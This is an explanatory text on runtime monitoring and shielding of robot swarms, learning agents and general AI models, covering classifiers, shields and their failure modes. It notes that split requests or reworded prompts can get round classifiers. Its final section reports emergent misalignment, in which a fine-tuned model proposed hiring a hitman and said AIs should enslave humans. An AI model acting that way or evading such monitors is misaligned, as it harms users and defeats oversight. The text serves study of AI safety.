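*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a method for automatically generating a monitor from a temporal-logic formula. The monitor is a finite-state machine that reads one event at a time and outputs a verdict after each. The verdict is "violated" if no possible continuation could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if no continuation could break it, and "undecided" otherwise. The method works out the possible continuations before the system starts, so the running monitor only has to look up its next state.

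Monitoring is useless for some rules. Without the 100-second limit, the cloakroom rule would require only that a robot outside the delivery site eventually move again. A robot that has stood still for an hour may still move, so the monitor would never reach a verdict. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls the beginning of a run "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a definite verdict. A deadline solves the problem here, but no monitor can enforce certain other properties.

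Small differences between the rule and the monitor also matter. AERoS sketches a monitor that checks for a velocity of zero and a counter of at least 100 but doesn't mention the delivery site. Implemented as written, it would raise alarms about robots that are allowed to wait there. The choice of sensor matters too, because a robot stuck against a box with its wheels spinning will appear to be moving if the monitor measures wheel rotation.

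### When no robot can observe the whole swarm

Each robot can monitor the 100-second rule with its own counter. Monitoring limits on the whole group requires the robots' combined records. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), so does monitoring rules about the order in which different robots act.

The cloakroom's limit of under 10% stationary robots allows only one robot in a swarm of 20 to stand still outside the delivery site. Suppose 18 robots report that they are moving, one reports that it is standing still outside the site, and one sends nothing. The monitor can't tell whether the swarm meets the limit, because the silent robot could be moving or could be a second one standing still outside the site.

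Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that this problem has no complete solution. They consider a violation that can be detected only with evidence from at least two robots. In one run, the violation happens but a crucial message never arrives. In another, the violation doesn't happen, so no robot sends that message. The monitor receives the same information in both runs, so any definite verdict will be wrong in one of them. A monitor that must answer by a deadline and never be wrong therefore needs to be able to answer "unknown".

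An outcome is "undecided" when the monitor has all the facts but it depends on the future, as in the table. Here the outcome is "unknown" because the event has already happened or not happened, but the monitor lacks the evidence to determine which. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds further verdicts for monitors with a limited view, including one for cases where the outcome is unknown and the monitor will never be able to detect a violation. Given that verdict, an assurer would add a sensor instead of waiting longer.

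Kekatos and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by having each robot number its reports. If reports 7 and 9 arrive without 8, the monitor detects that 8 is missing. Numbering alone can't reveal that a robot's last report is missing, so each robot also regularly sends a short summary with its latest number. If the summary doesn't arrive on time, the monitor treats the robot as silent rather than idle.

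The test used four simulated surveillance drones whose plans came from a language model. Some runs had no faults, and in others a message went missing or one drone was jammed. Monitors on the individual drones gave a false all-clear in all nine incidents, because no single drone had enough evidence to recognise a violation. A central monitor that ignored missing reports gave a false all-clear in three incidents, and the new protocol gave none. Leaving out the summaries saved less than 7% of the data but produced false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks.

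The protocol was cautious enough to return "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks even when the drones sent every report and summary. Most of the runs included deliberate faults, so ordinary use should produce fewer "unknown" verdicts. But stopping the swarm at each one would lose a lot of its work, and an operator who ignored them all would again be assuming that the swarm is safe when nothing has been reported.

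A monitor also needs an accurate count of the robots. If staff remove one robot to charge it, the number that makes up 10% of the swarm changes. Kekatos and colleagues compared drones that had left a mission with drones that had been silenced. Treating quiet drones as departed produced 24 false all-clears, while treating them as present left open 27 questions that the monitor could have settled. Both problems disappeared once the drones reported arrivals and departures as numbered messages. The protocol still relies on drones to report their own behaviour accurately, so a drone with a broken speed sensor could cause errors.

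### Detecting patterns that nobody described

A written rule catches only the kinds of trouble that someone thought of. *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) therefore presents DETect, which looks for new collective behaviour without a prior description of it. DETect relies on the effect that a group pattern has on the group's members. For example, drivers in a traffic jam slow down and end up closer together.

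Each agent runs DETect itself, selecting which of its own properties and features of its surroundings to track and watching for changes in the statistical relationship between them. When an agent detects a significant change, it consults its neighbours. If enough agents have detected a similar change at the same time, they classify it as emergence and raise an event.

O'Toole's thesis, *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems* (2016), tested DETect on simulated flocking, pedestrians and traffic. DETect detected the pattern forming in all three simulations, but detected it ending only in the pedestrian and traffic simulations. *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (Chen, Du and Wang, 2024) later set a harder test, in which an alarm had to come close to the moment when a pattern formed or broke up. It also introduced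 a neural-network method that collects one number from each agent and analyses where in the area the changes are happening.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes the method caught. A perfect score is 1.

| Simulation | Pattern | DETect | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 birds | Flocking | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 382 pedestrians | Lanes of people walking in opposite directions | 0.21 | 0.94 |
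| 2,522 cars in Manhattan | Widespread congestion | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Both methods did badly on congestion, the only one of the three patterns that is plainly harmful. The good score for pedestrians should also be treated with some caution, because the newer method had trained on other runs of the same simulation. Chen and colleagues knew of no test set based purely on real-world data.

Even with perfect accuracy, DETect would not separate intended emergence from emergent failure. It raises the same kind of event for a flock, orderly lanes and a traffic jam, although lanes help pedestrians get past one another and a jam delays drivers. A person or a second monitor has to compare the new pattern with the requirements before anyone decides to stop it. Sometimes the harm comes from a pattern ending, such as when a swarm that should stay together breaks up, and DETect missed the end of flocking.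 A detector that looks for changes may also miss a swarm that has behaved badly from the start.

### Recognising a faulty robot

A monitor can look for individual robots that may cause trouble instead of looking for patterns in the group. In *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, Lee, Milner and Hauert (2022) used simulations of robots carrying boxes to find out which measurements separate faulty robots from healthy ones. They scored each measurement from 0 (no use) to 1 (perfect separation), using only information a robot could collect itself.

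Velocity scored 1.00 for robots that had stopped completely, but only 0.44 for robots at 10% of full speed and 0.10 for robots at half speed, for which no measurement scored above 0.19. The number of boxes a robot had delivered was the best sign that it could no longer lift them, scoring 0.72, and the number of objects in its view was the best sign of a camera failure, scoring 0.91. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to detect faults in a robot or its neighbours. The method worked well in simulation whatever share of the swarm was faulty.

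*Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution* (Lee and Hauert, 2023) tested how a robot should respond to its own fault. The study assumed the robot detected the fault immediately and tried six responses, including freezing the robot and removing it from the swarm. When the fault was that a robot moved at half speed, all six responses made the swarm deliver fewer boxes, with scores between −0.22 and −0.32 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. A slow robot still delivers boxes, so a perfect detector combined with any of these responses would have been worse than no detector. These were preliminary trials with one kind of fault at a time, but they show why the response needs testing as well as the detector.

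### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Let *d* be the time it takes to detect a problem, *r* the time it takes to respond, and *w* the interval between the first visible sign and the harm. The monitor can prevent the harm only if

*d* + *r* < *w*

If a robot stalls in front of the fire exit and a worker needs 60 seconds to move it, the 100-second rule leaves the exit blocked for at least 160 seconds. That could be far too long in a fire, even though the monitor has worked correctly. A separate warning after 10 seconds would help, but it would also produce more alarms about robots that were about to move anyway.

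*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* reports how long collision checks took during outdoor flights with eight drones. Every half second, each drone calculated the region it could reach in the next four seconds and sent it to the others. If two regions overlapped, the drones braked. Each check took about half a second, and the paper attributes most of that time to the radio.

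Only about 60% of the messages arrived. If losses are independent, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at least one of five gets through about 99% of the time. The fifth message leaves two seconds after the first and takes about half a second to arrive. If it is the first to get through, 1.5 of the original four seconds remain. A drone flying at 10 m/s towards a stationary one would then have 15 m left, which is enough if it can brake at about 3.3 m/s². But interference can wipe out several messages in a row, so the 99% is probably too high. In later flights, the slowest message took nearly 2.8 seconds to arrive.

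Faster detection can also mean more false alarms. When the drones' computers had only 0.001 seconds to calculate the regions, the results were so coarse that two drones' regions overlapped, and the drones appeared to be on a collision course. With 0.05 seconds, the overlap disappeared. Looking further ahead also leads to more false alarms, because the regions grow with time and overlap more often.

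Gradual faults leave more time to respond. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated robots digging a tunnel while dust slowly wore out their motors and digging tools. A worn motor draws more power before it slows down, so each robot monitored its own power use. It kept up to 50 readings, which covered five seconds of an activity, and raised an alarm if their median, which a brief spike barely affects, was too high.

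In these simulations, power use nearly doubled before wear had any noticeable effect on movement. At the average rate of wear, this increase took about 200 seconds, so five seconds of readings left a robot plenty of time to drive back for maintenance. O'Keeffe and Millard report that the approach improved performance and prevented robot failures in the cases they tested. The approach would not help with a motor that breaks without warning.

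### How many alarms are false

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is harmful. An episode might be a robot's trip across the cloakroom or a conversation with a language model. The monitor detects 95% of harmful episodes and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. In a million episodes:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor raises an alarm in 9,999 of them.

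Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, because harmless episodes are so common. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Let *L* be the loss that a correct alarm prevents and *C* the loss caused by responding to a false one. The monitor is worth having if 95*L* is greater than 9,999*C*, which means *L* must be more than about 105 times *C*. The monitor easily meets this condition if an alarm makes a robot pause for two seconds to avoid injuring someone, but it may not if every alarm shuts down the whole cloakroom.

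Most monitors produce a score, and the designers choose the threshold at which it becomes an alarm. If *p* is the probability that an episode is harmful given its score, responding prevents an expected loss of *pL* and wastes an expected (1 − *p*)*C*. It is therefore worth responding when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 999 times *C*, the monitor should respond whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%.

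Lowering the threshold catches more harm, but each extra catch usually brings more false alarms than the last. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate to 99% and the false alarm rate to 5%. The monitor then catches four more harmful episodes but adds 39,996 false alarms, nearly 10,000 for each extra catch. The overall average of false alarms per catch would not show this increase.

Different responses can have different thresholds. A cloakroom robot might slow down at a faint sign of danger and call a worker only at a strong one. A second monitor also helps. If it has the same error rates as the first, examines only the 10,094 alarms, and makes mistakes independently, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. In practice, two monitors that rely on similar information tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

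To choose the threshold, the team has to measure the benefit lost as well as the harm prevented, which is all that Auto GCAS's count of saves records. It could, for example, let the monitor record alarms for a while without acting on them, then check how many of those episodes ended well. Missed harm is harder to measure. In the example, only five of the nearly 990,000 episodes that raised no alarm are harmful, so a random check of 1,000 would almost certainly find none. The team therefore has to estimate the detection rate from deliberate tests, which may not resemble real misuse or faults.

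### Classifiers for general models

Nobody can write a temporal-logic formula for "helps someone make a biological weapon", so developers of general models use classifiers, which are models that learn from examples to score text. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss a dangerous task that someone has split across several accounts. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity, including features linked to misalignment.

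*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that its input and output classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing needed by a classifier that fully checks every exchange. A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals in a million requests. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

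A system can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces *C*, because a user whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of the remaining loss in performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The difference of about five percentage points between the two groups is only a rough measure of the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

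The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. These questions are close to the subjects the safeguards cover, so most users would probably see a far smaller drop. The result also shows why evaluators have to state which version they tested. Scores without the safeguards apply to a model the public can't use, and scores with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

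Anthropic initially treated requests about developing advanced AI models differently. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the relevant passage from Fable 5's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its safeguards. According to that passage, Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. Instead, the safeguards would make its help less effective, and they would "not be visible to the user".

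Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, according to statements Willison collected. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs added that the company was adjusting its biology and cybersecurity classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests, and told users how to report mistakes.

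Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, since someone who sees it trigger can reword the request and try again, but it also conceals false alarms. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was too difficult for the model or a classifier wrongly flagged it, so they have nothing specific to report. Anthropic could still estimate the error rate by reviewing flagged requests itself, but it would lose reports from the people affected by the errors, and outsiders would have no good way to check its estimate.

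## Shielding an agent that learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy to get more reward. It starts out acting more or less at random, so it will eventually try any dangerous action available to it.

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions during and after training. Like the Simplex switch, it lets an untrusted controller act as long as that is safe, but it usually leaves the agent a choice of safe actions instead of imposing one fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields of this kind for learning agents.

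### Building a shield for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent controls the valve that fills the tank and has to learn how to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it also has to stay in its new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Building the shield takes five steps:

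1. Engineers describe the environment, keeping only what matters for safety. Here that is the water level and how fast it can change: 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. They leave out the heater.
2. They write the requirement as a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen and that any violation shows within a finite stretch of one run.
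3. A program combines the two into a game. The agent chooses the valve's position, and an opponent standing for the environment chooses the flows in the least convenient way. The tank's game has 602 states, which record the water level and how long the valve must stay where it is.
4. The program finds the states from which the agent can keep the tank safe forever, whatever the opponent does.
5. In each of these states, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another of them.

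Step 4 works by elimination. Let *W*₀ be the set of states that meet the requirement. The program then repeatedly computes

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₖ with at least one action that leads back into *W*ₖ, whatever the environment does

until a round removes nothing. Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. The level could reach 100 and break the requirement, so the first round removes this state. The second round removes 96 litres with two seconds to go, and the third removes 94 litres with three seconds to go. The finished shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also stops the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before the valve may open again.

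Alshiekh and colleagues aim for minimal interference, so the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation. They prove that for every blocked action, some environment that fits the model would make a violation possible, whatever the agent did next. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the model. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was below 10 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve whenever the tank held more than 69 litres. The tank would be just as safe, but the agent would have much less room to save energy.

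### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Preemptive shields need a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. Post-posed shields work with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training. The agent can also give a post-posed shield a ranking of actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

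When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designers have to decide what the agent should learn from its original choice. They can penalize the choice, which teaches the agent to avoid it, or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned, which gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, since even penalties don't guarantee that the agent will stop making unsafe choices.

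They tested shields in four kinds of simulation:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without crashing. One grid contained bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two steps, and the other a moving opponent. Only agents without a shield ended up with negative rewards. In the grid with the opponent, the only agent to find the best path was one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices.
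- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent scored about as well as before and never broke either rule.
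- In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. These results show that safety need not slow learning down, but the environments were small, and the models of the grid worlds were exact. The guarantee lapses if the model is wrong, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The game therefore counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent. If a larger pipe delivered 3 litres a second, for example, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank even with the shield in place.

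### Allowing a small risk

A shield that forbids any action that might cause harm can rule out almost everything. On a slippery floor, for example, nearly any step near a pit carries some risk. The usual remedy is to set a threshold for acceptable risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* tried this in 2018 on the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, with a shield that looked ten steps ahead.

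Let *σ*(*a*) be the probability of staying safe if the agent takes action *a* now and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows *a* if

*σ*(*a*) ≥ *δ* × (the highest *σ* of any available action)

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three actions keep the agent safe with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and *δ* is 0.95. The cut-off is 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94, so the shield allows the actions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 and blocks the third.

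The shield applies this test to each decision separately, so risk can accumulate over a run. An agent that makes 20 choices, each with an independent 5% risk, has only a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 probability of staying safe throughout, even though every choice passed the test. If it had taken the safest action each time, with a 1% risk, the probability would have been 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. Hashimoto and colleagues give a related warning about their own method, which certifies a set of safe actions at each stage of a run. If an agent picks freely from these sets, the guarantee for the whole run may not hold.

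A shield could instead keep a tally of risk. With a fixed limit, each choice could carry only about 0.5% risk if the agent is to stay safe with a probability of 0.9 over 20 choices. With a tally, the shield could permit two choices at 5% risk each, since 0.95² ≈ 0.9, and then allow only risk-free actions. This suits an agent that needs one or two bold moves, but the shield's decisions then depend on what has happened so far.

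Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that even a shield with a perfect memory can't fully solve the problem. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance.) Their proof uses a small example in which the probability of harm must not exceed 0.5 and a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room offers one harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one room, whichever room it is, has an overall risk of 0.5 and meets the requirement, but an agent that would choose it in both rooms has a risk of 1.

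Now the robot is in the left room and the agent proposes the harmful action. The shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the right room. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, the third agent is unsafe. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that met the requirement. Heck and colleagues show that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone. When the limit is exactly zero, a classical shield like the one for the water tank does both.

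In practice, the solution is to give up some permissiveness. Heck and colleagues start with a classical shield and add permitted choices one at a time, checking after each addition that the worst agent the shield would allow still meets the limit. In the two-room example, whichever room comes up first gets the permission. Choices can also be added while the shield is in use. The shield blocks an unfamiliar choice the first time and, if the check succeeds, permits it from the next run onwards. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee.

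The table shows results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The threshold shield is a variant that limits how much risk an action may add.

| Task and limit on risk | No shield | Classical shield | Threshold shield | Shield built during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
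| Slippery corridor, 20% | 12.5% | 0%, allowed 2% | 12.5%, allowed 74% | 12.5%, allowed 94% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, allowed 77% | 47.9%, allowed 100% | 4.7%, allowed 84% |
| Drone delivery on a large map, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, allowed 16% | 13.9%, allowed 92% | 19.7%, allowed 73% |

In the corridor, the agent met the requirement without a shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its choices. In power management, the threshold shield had no effect. In the drone task, the threshold shield was both safer and more permissive than the new shield, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

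The impossibility proof assumes that the shield receives only the agent's proposed choices. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that also requires the agent, with each action, to divide its remaining allowance of risk among the possible outcomes. In the two-room example, the agent would have to assign its whole allowance to one room before the coin toss, and the shield would then block the harmful action in the other. Under mild assumptions, every agent that follows this shield is safe, and a safe agent loses almost no reward by using it. However, designers can't simply add the shield to an existing agent, because the agent must learn to allocate risk as well as to act.

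### When the model is wrong or unknown

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities in a model, so they estimate them from data. If an action caused no harm in 20 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, and a shield built on that estimate will allow it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an interval instead. At the 95% level, the upper end of the interval is about 17% after 20 harmless trials and 0.2% after 2,000. Their robust shield assumes the worst probability within each interval.

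They compared the robust shield with two others, one built on simple estimates and one given the true probabilities. They tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using from 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With the shield built on simple estimates, the agent often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. With the robust shield, it met the requirement wherever the team could build one. When samples were few, the robust shield was so restrictive that it reduced rewards, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the team couldn't build one until they had collected more data. As the number of samples grew, the agent's rewards with the robust shield approached those with the shield given the true probabilities.

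Each evaluation used only 15 runs, and a perfect score on 15 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, so the guarantee depends mainly on the proof. The method also needs a simulator in which someone can safely try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do without the simulator and let the shield improve while the agent learns. Their method needs a list of possible outcomes at the start, but not their probabilities. It estimates those from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. They ran each set-up 100 times in five simulated environments and compared the results with those of an unshielded agent penalised for unsafe behaviour and an agent whose shield had the true model.

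In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true model. The largest benefits came in two environments:

- At a crossroads, one road was safe and the other paid more but carried a risk at every step. The unshielded agent took the risky road, earned 9.57 and came to harm in 40.1% of runs. With the adaptive shield, the agent took the safe road and earned 5.12.
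- Near a gravity well, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints without crashing. The unshielded agent earned 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of runs. The adaptive shield cut crashes to 3.9% and the reward to 8.27. A shield with the true model allowed slightly more crashes, 4.5%, but a reward of 19.86, so much of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the environment.

At the crossroads, a shield with a lookahead of 100 steps blocked the risky road, but with 75 steps or fewer the agent took that road and came to harm as often as with no shield. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut crashes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward also fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

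A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less restrictive, because an unfamiliar action has a wide interval and the shield treats it like a dangerous one. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the shield kept the agent on a flawed route because there was too little data on the alternatives. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action 5% of the time without consulting the shield. When they limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the environments. But without that limit, the chance of at least one unchecked action in an episode of 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This may be acceptable for a robot that can only bump into things, but not for one that could injure somebody.

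A shield that learns from data also needs an independent check. If a program searches the data for the largest set of states that looks safe, some states will qualify because of chance errors, and the same data can't show which ones. Hashimoto and colleagues propose using one batch of data to suggest a larger safe set and a fresh batch to certify it. The old shield stays in place until the new one passes.

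### Tools that compute shields automatically

Shields are still rare in practice, partly because building one took expertise in formal verification. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that connects shields to standard training software. The user supplies a model, a requirement and a threshold, and the library calculates the risk of every action in every state before training starts. For a family of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, it also generates the model automatically.

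In one of these worlds, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. With either threshold, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. In another world, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk, even if the opponent made the worst possible moves. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably. Each result is an average of only five training runs.

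TempestPy applies its threshold to each decision, so small risks can still add up over a run unless the threshold is zero. It also has to store every state separately, which limits it to small environments. Automation removes most of the programming work, but outside MiniGridSafe someone still has to write the model and decide what belongs in it.

### Shielding several agents

With several agents, whether an action is safe can depend on what the others do. A central shield therefore treats the whole group as one player. It can enforce limits on the group, such as the weight limit on the platform that four robots would overload, while still letting any three of them on.

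The number of joint states soon makes a central shield impossible to compute, just as it hinders model checking of swarms. With ten robots that have five actions each, the shield must also choose among nearly ten million joint actions in every state. The same problem arose in the 2018 Pac-Man experiments with the ghosts that chase the player. Even after the researchers reduced the model to what mattered for safety, it was so large that they had to build the shield in independent pieces.

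Factored shields divide the problem, for example by region. Suppose a floor has four regions of 25 squares, and each region may hold at most three robots. Each of the three can be on any of the 25 squares or absent, so a region's shield handles at most 26³ = 17,576 combinations. However, neighbouring shields must coordinate every crossing, and a fourth robot has to wait outside a region even when it could enter safely. Factoring also works poorly for requirements that involve the whole floor, such as a limit on the total number of stationary robots.

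A decentralised shield runs on each robot and uses only what that robot can observe. It is the easiest kind to scale, but without information about the other robots it has to allow for the worst case. Two robots at a narrow doorway would both stay out, since either might enter at any moment. Pranger and Könighofer point to work that addresses this by having each agent's shield guarantee some behaviour that the other shields can assume. At the doorway, the shield of the robot on the right could guarantee that it gives way. Each robot's safety then depends on the others' guarantees holding, and if the robot with priority stalls, the other may wait forever. On the platform, if four decentralised shields exchange no messages, the three robots that may ever use it would have to be fixed in advance.

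Risks also add up across agents, as they do over time. If ten robots each have a shield that limits the risk to 1%, and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten stay safe is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. An assurer who needs 0.99 for the group must require about 0.999 from each robot.

### Agents that come to rely on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to be safe by itself. This is most likely when the designers credit an unsafe choice with the reward for its safe replacement, because driving at a wall then gets the same reward as steering away from it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) examined how such safeguards affect training on a simulated pendulum and a spacecraft docking task. In *CBF-RL* (2025), agents that trained with only a safety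 filter came to rely on it, doing well while it was active and much worse once the researchers removed it. Agents that trained with both the filter and rewards for safe behaviour could still reach their goal without the filter.

Training with the shield in place has advantages too. In *FAITH* (2026), agents earned less and were slightly less safe if their training did not account for the filter's corrections. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to control machines with as few updates as possible. Removing the shield cut the average time between updates for a cart balancing a pole from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds and made control of the cart less accurate. The agents had apparently learned to use the freedom that a reliable safeguard gave them.

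Relying on the shield is therefore a problem if the shield will not always be there. Suppose a faulty sensor makes a shield miss one unsafe action in 1,000. If the agent proposes an unsafe action once in 10,000 steps, one unsafe action gets through every ten million steps on average. If the agent relies on the shield and proposes one every ten steps, one gets through every 10,000. An assurer should measure how often the shield intervenes and, in simulation, how the agent behaves without it, because a shield that intervenes constantly is the only defence against unsafe actions rather than a backup.

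Shields can also slow training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that one combination of filtering methods made training five times slower, but notes that other types of filter can be much faster.

### Which strategies survive, and which harms get through

A classical shield blocks a list of forbidden outcomes, so it permits any strategy that keeps the system within the safe states, including strategies no one foresaw. In hide-and-seek, a shield that kept agents inside the arena would have stopped the hiders from escaping, but it would still have allowed box surfing, as well as building shelters and using ramps.

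An agent may not find a strategy even if the shield permits it. Agents often reach a good strategy through clumsy early attempts, and if the shield blocks those attempts, the agent may never get to the skilled version. This loss is hard to notice because nobody can count strategies that never appeared. Training a second agent in simulation without the shield gives some idea of which strategies the shield keeps the first from finding.

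A shield does not prevent harms that its requirement or model leaves out. The Seaquest shield tracked depth, oxygen and divers, so it did nothing to stop the submarine from colliding with an enemy. The first step in building a shield is to discard everything that seems irrelevant to the requirement. If a discarded detail turns out to matter, the shield's log will not show the resulting harm, and an assurer who reads only the log will conclude that the system is working perfectly.

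## Training a general model to generalise the wanted way

Engineers can build a shield for a water tank, but not for a language model that answers questions on subjects as different as tax, grief and chemistry. Classifiers catch some harm, but a model that gives everyone slightly bad advice might never trigger one. Developers therefore also try to shape what the model learns.

Training a general model to generalise the wanted way is difficult because people value such a model for applying what it learned to cases its training never covered. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand polite replies to customers expects it to be polite when answering complaints nobody anticipated. Harmful traits can spread in the same way, even if the developer trained the model on only one narrow kind of bad example.

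### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer was code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as the researchers expected.

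The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when a user asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. This is called emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

The researchers measured this by asking the model eight open-ended questions many times and having a second model score each answer for harm and coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after the fine-tuning and never before it. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The questions leave plenty of room for a malicious answer, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would get one.

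Three comparisons narrowed down the cause:

- Models that learned from secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Models that learned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but showed no similar misbehaviour on innocent questions. The insecure-code models mostly still refused harmful requests.
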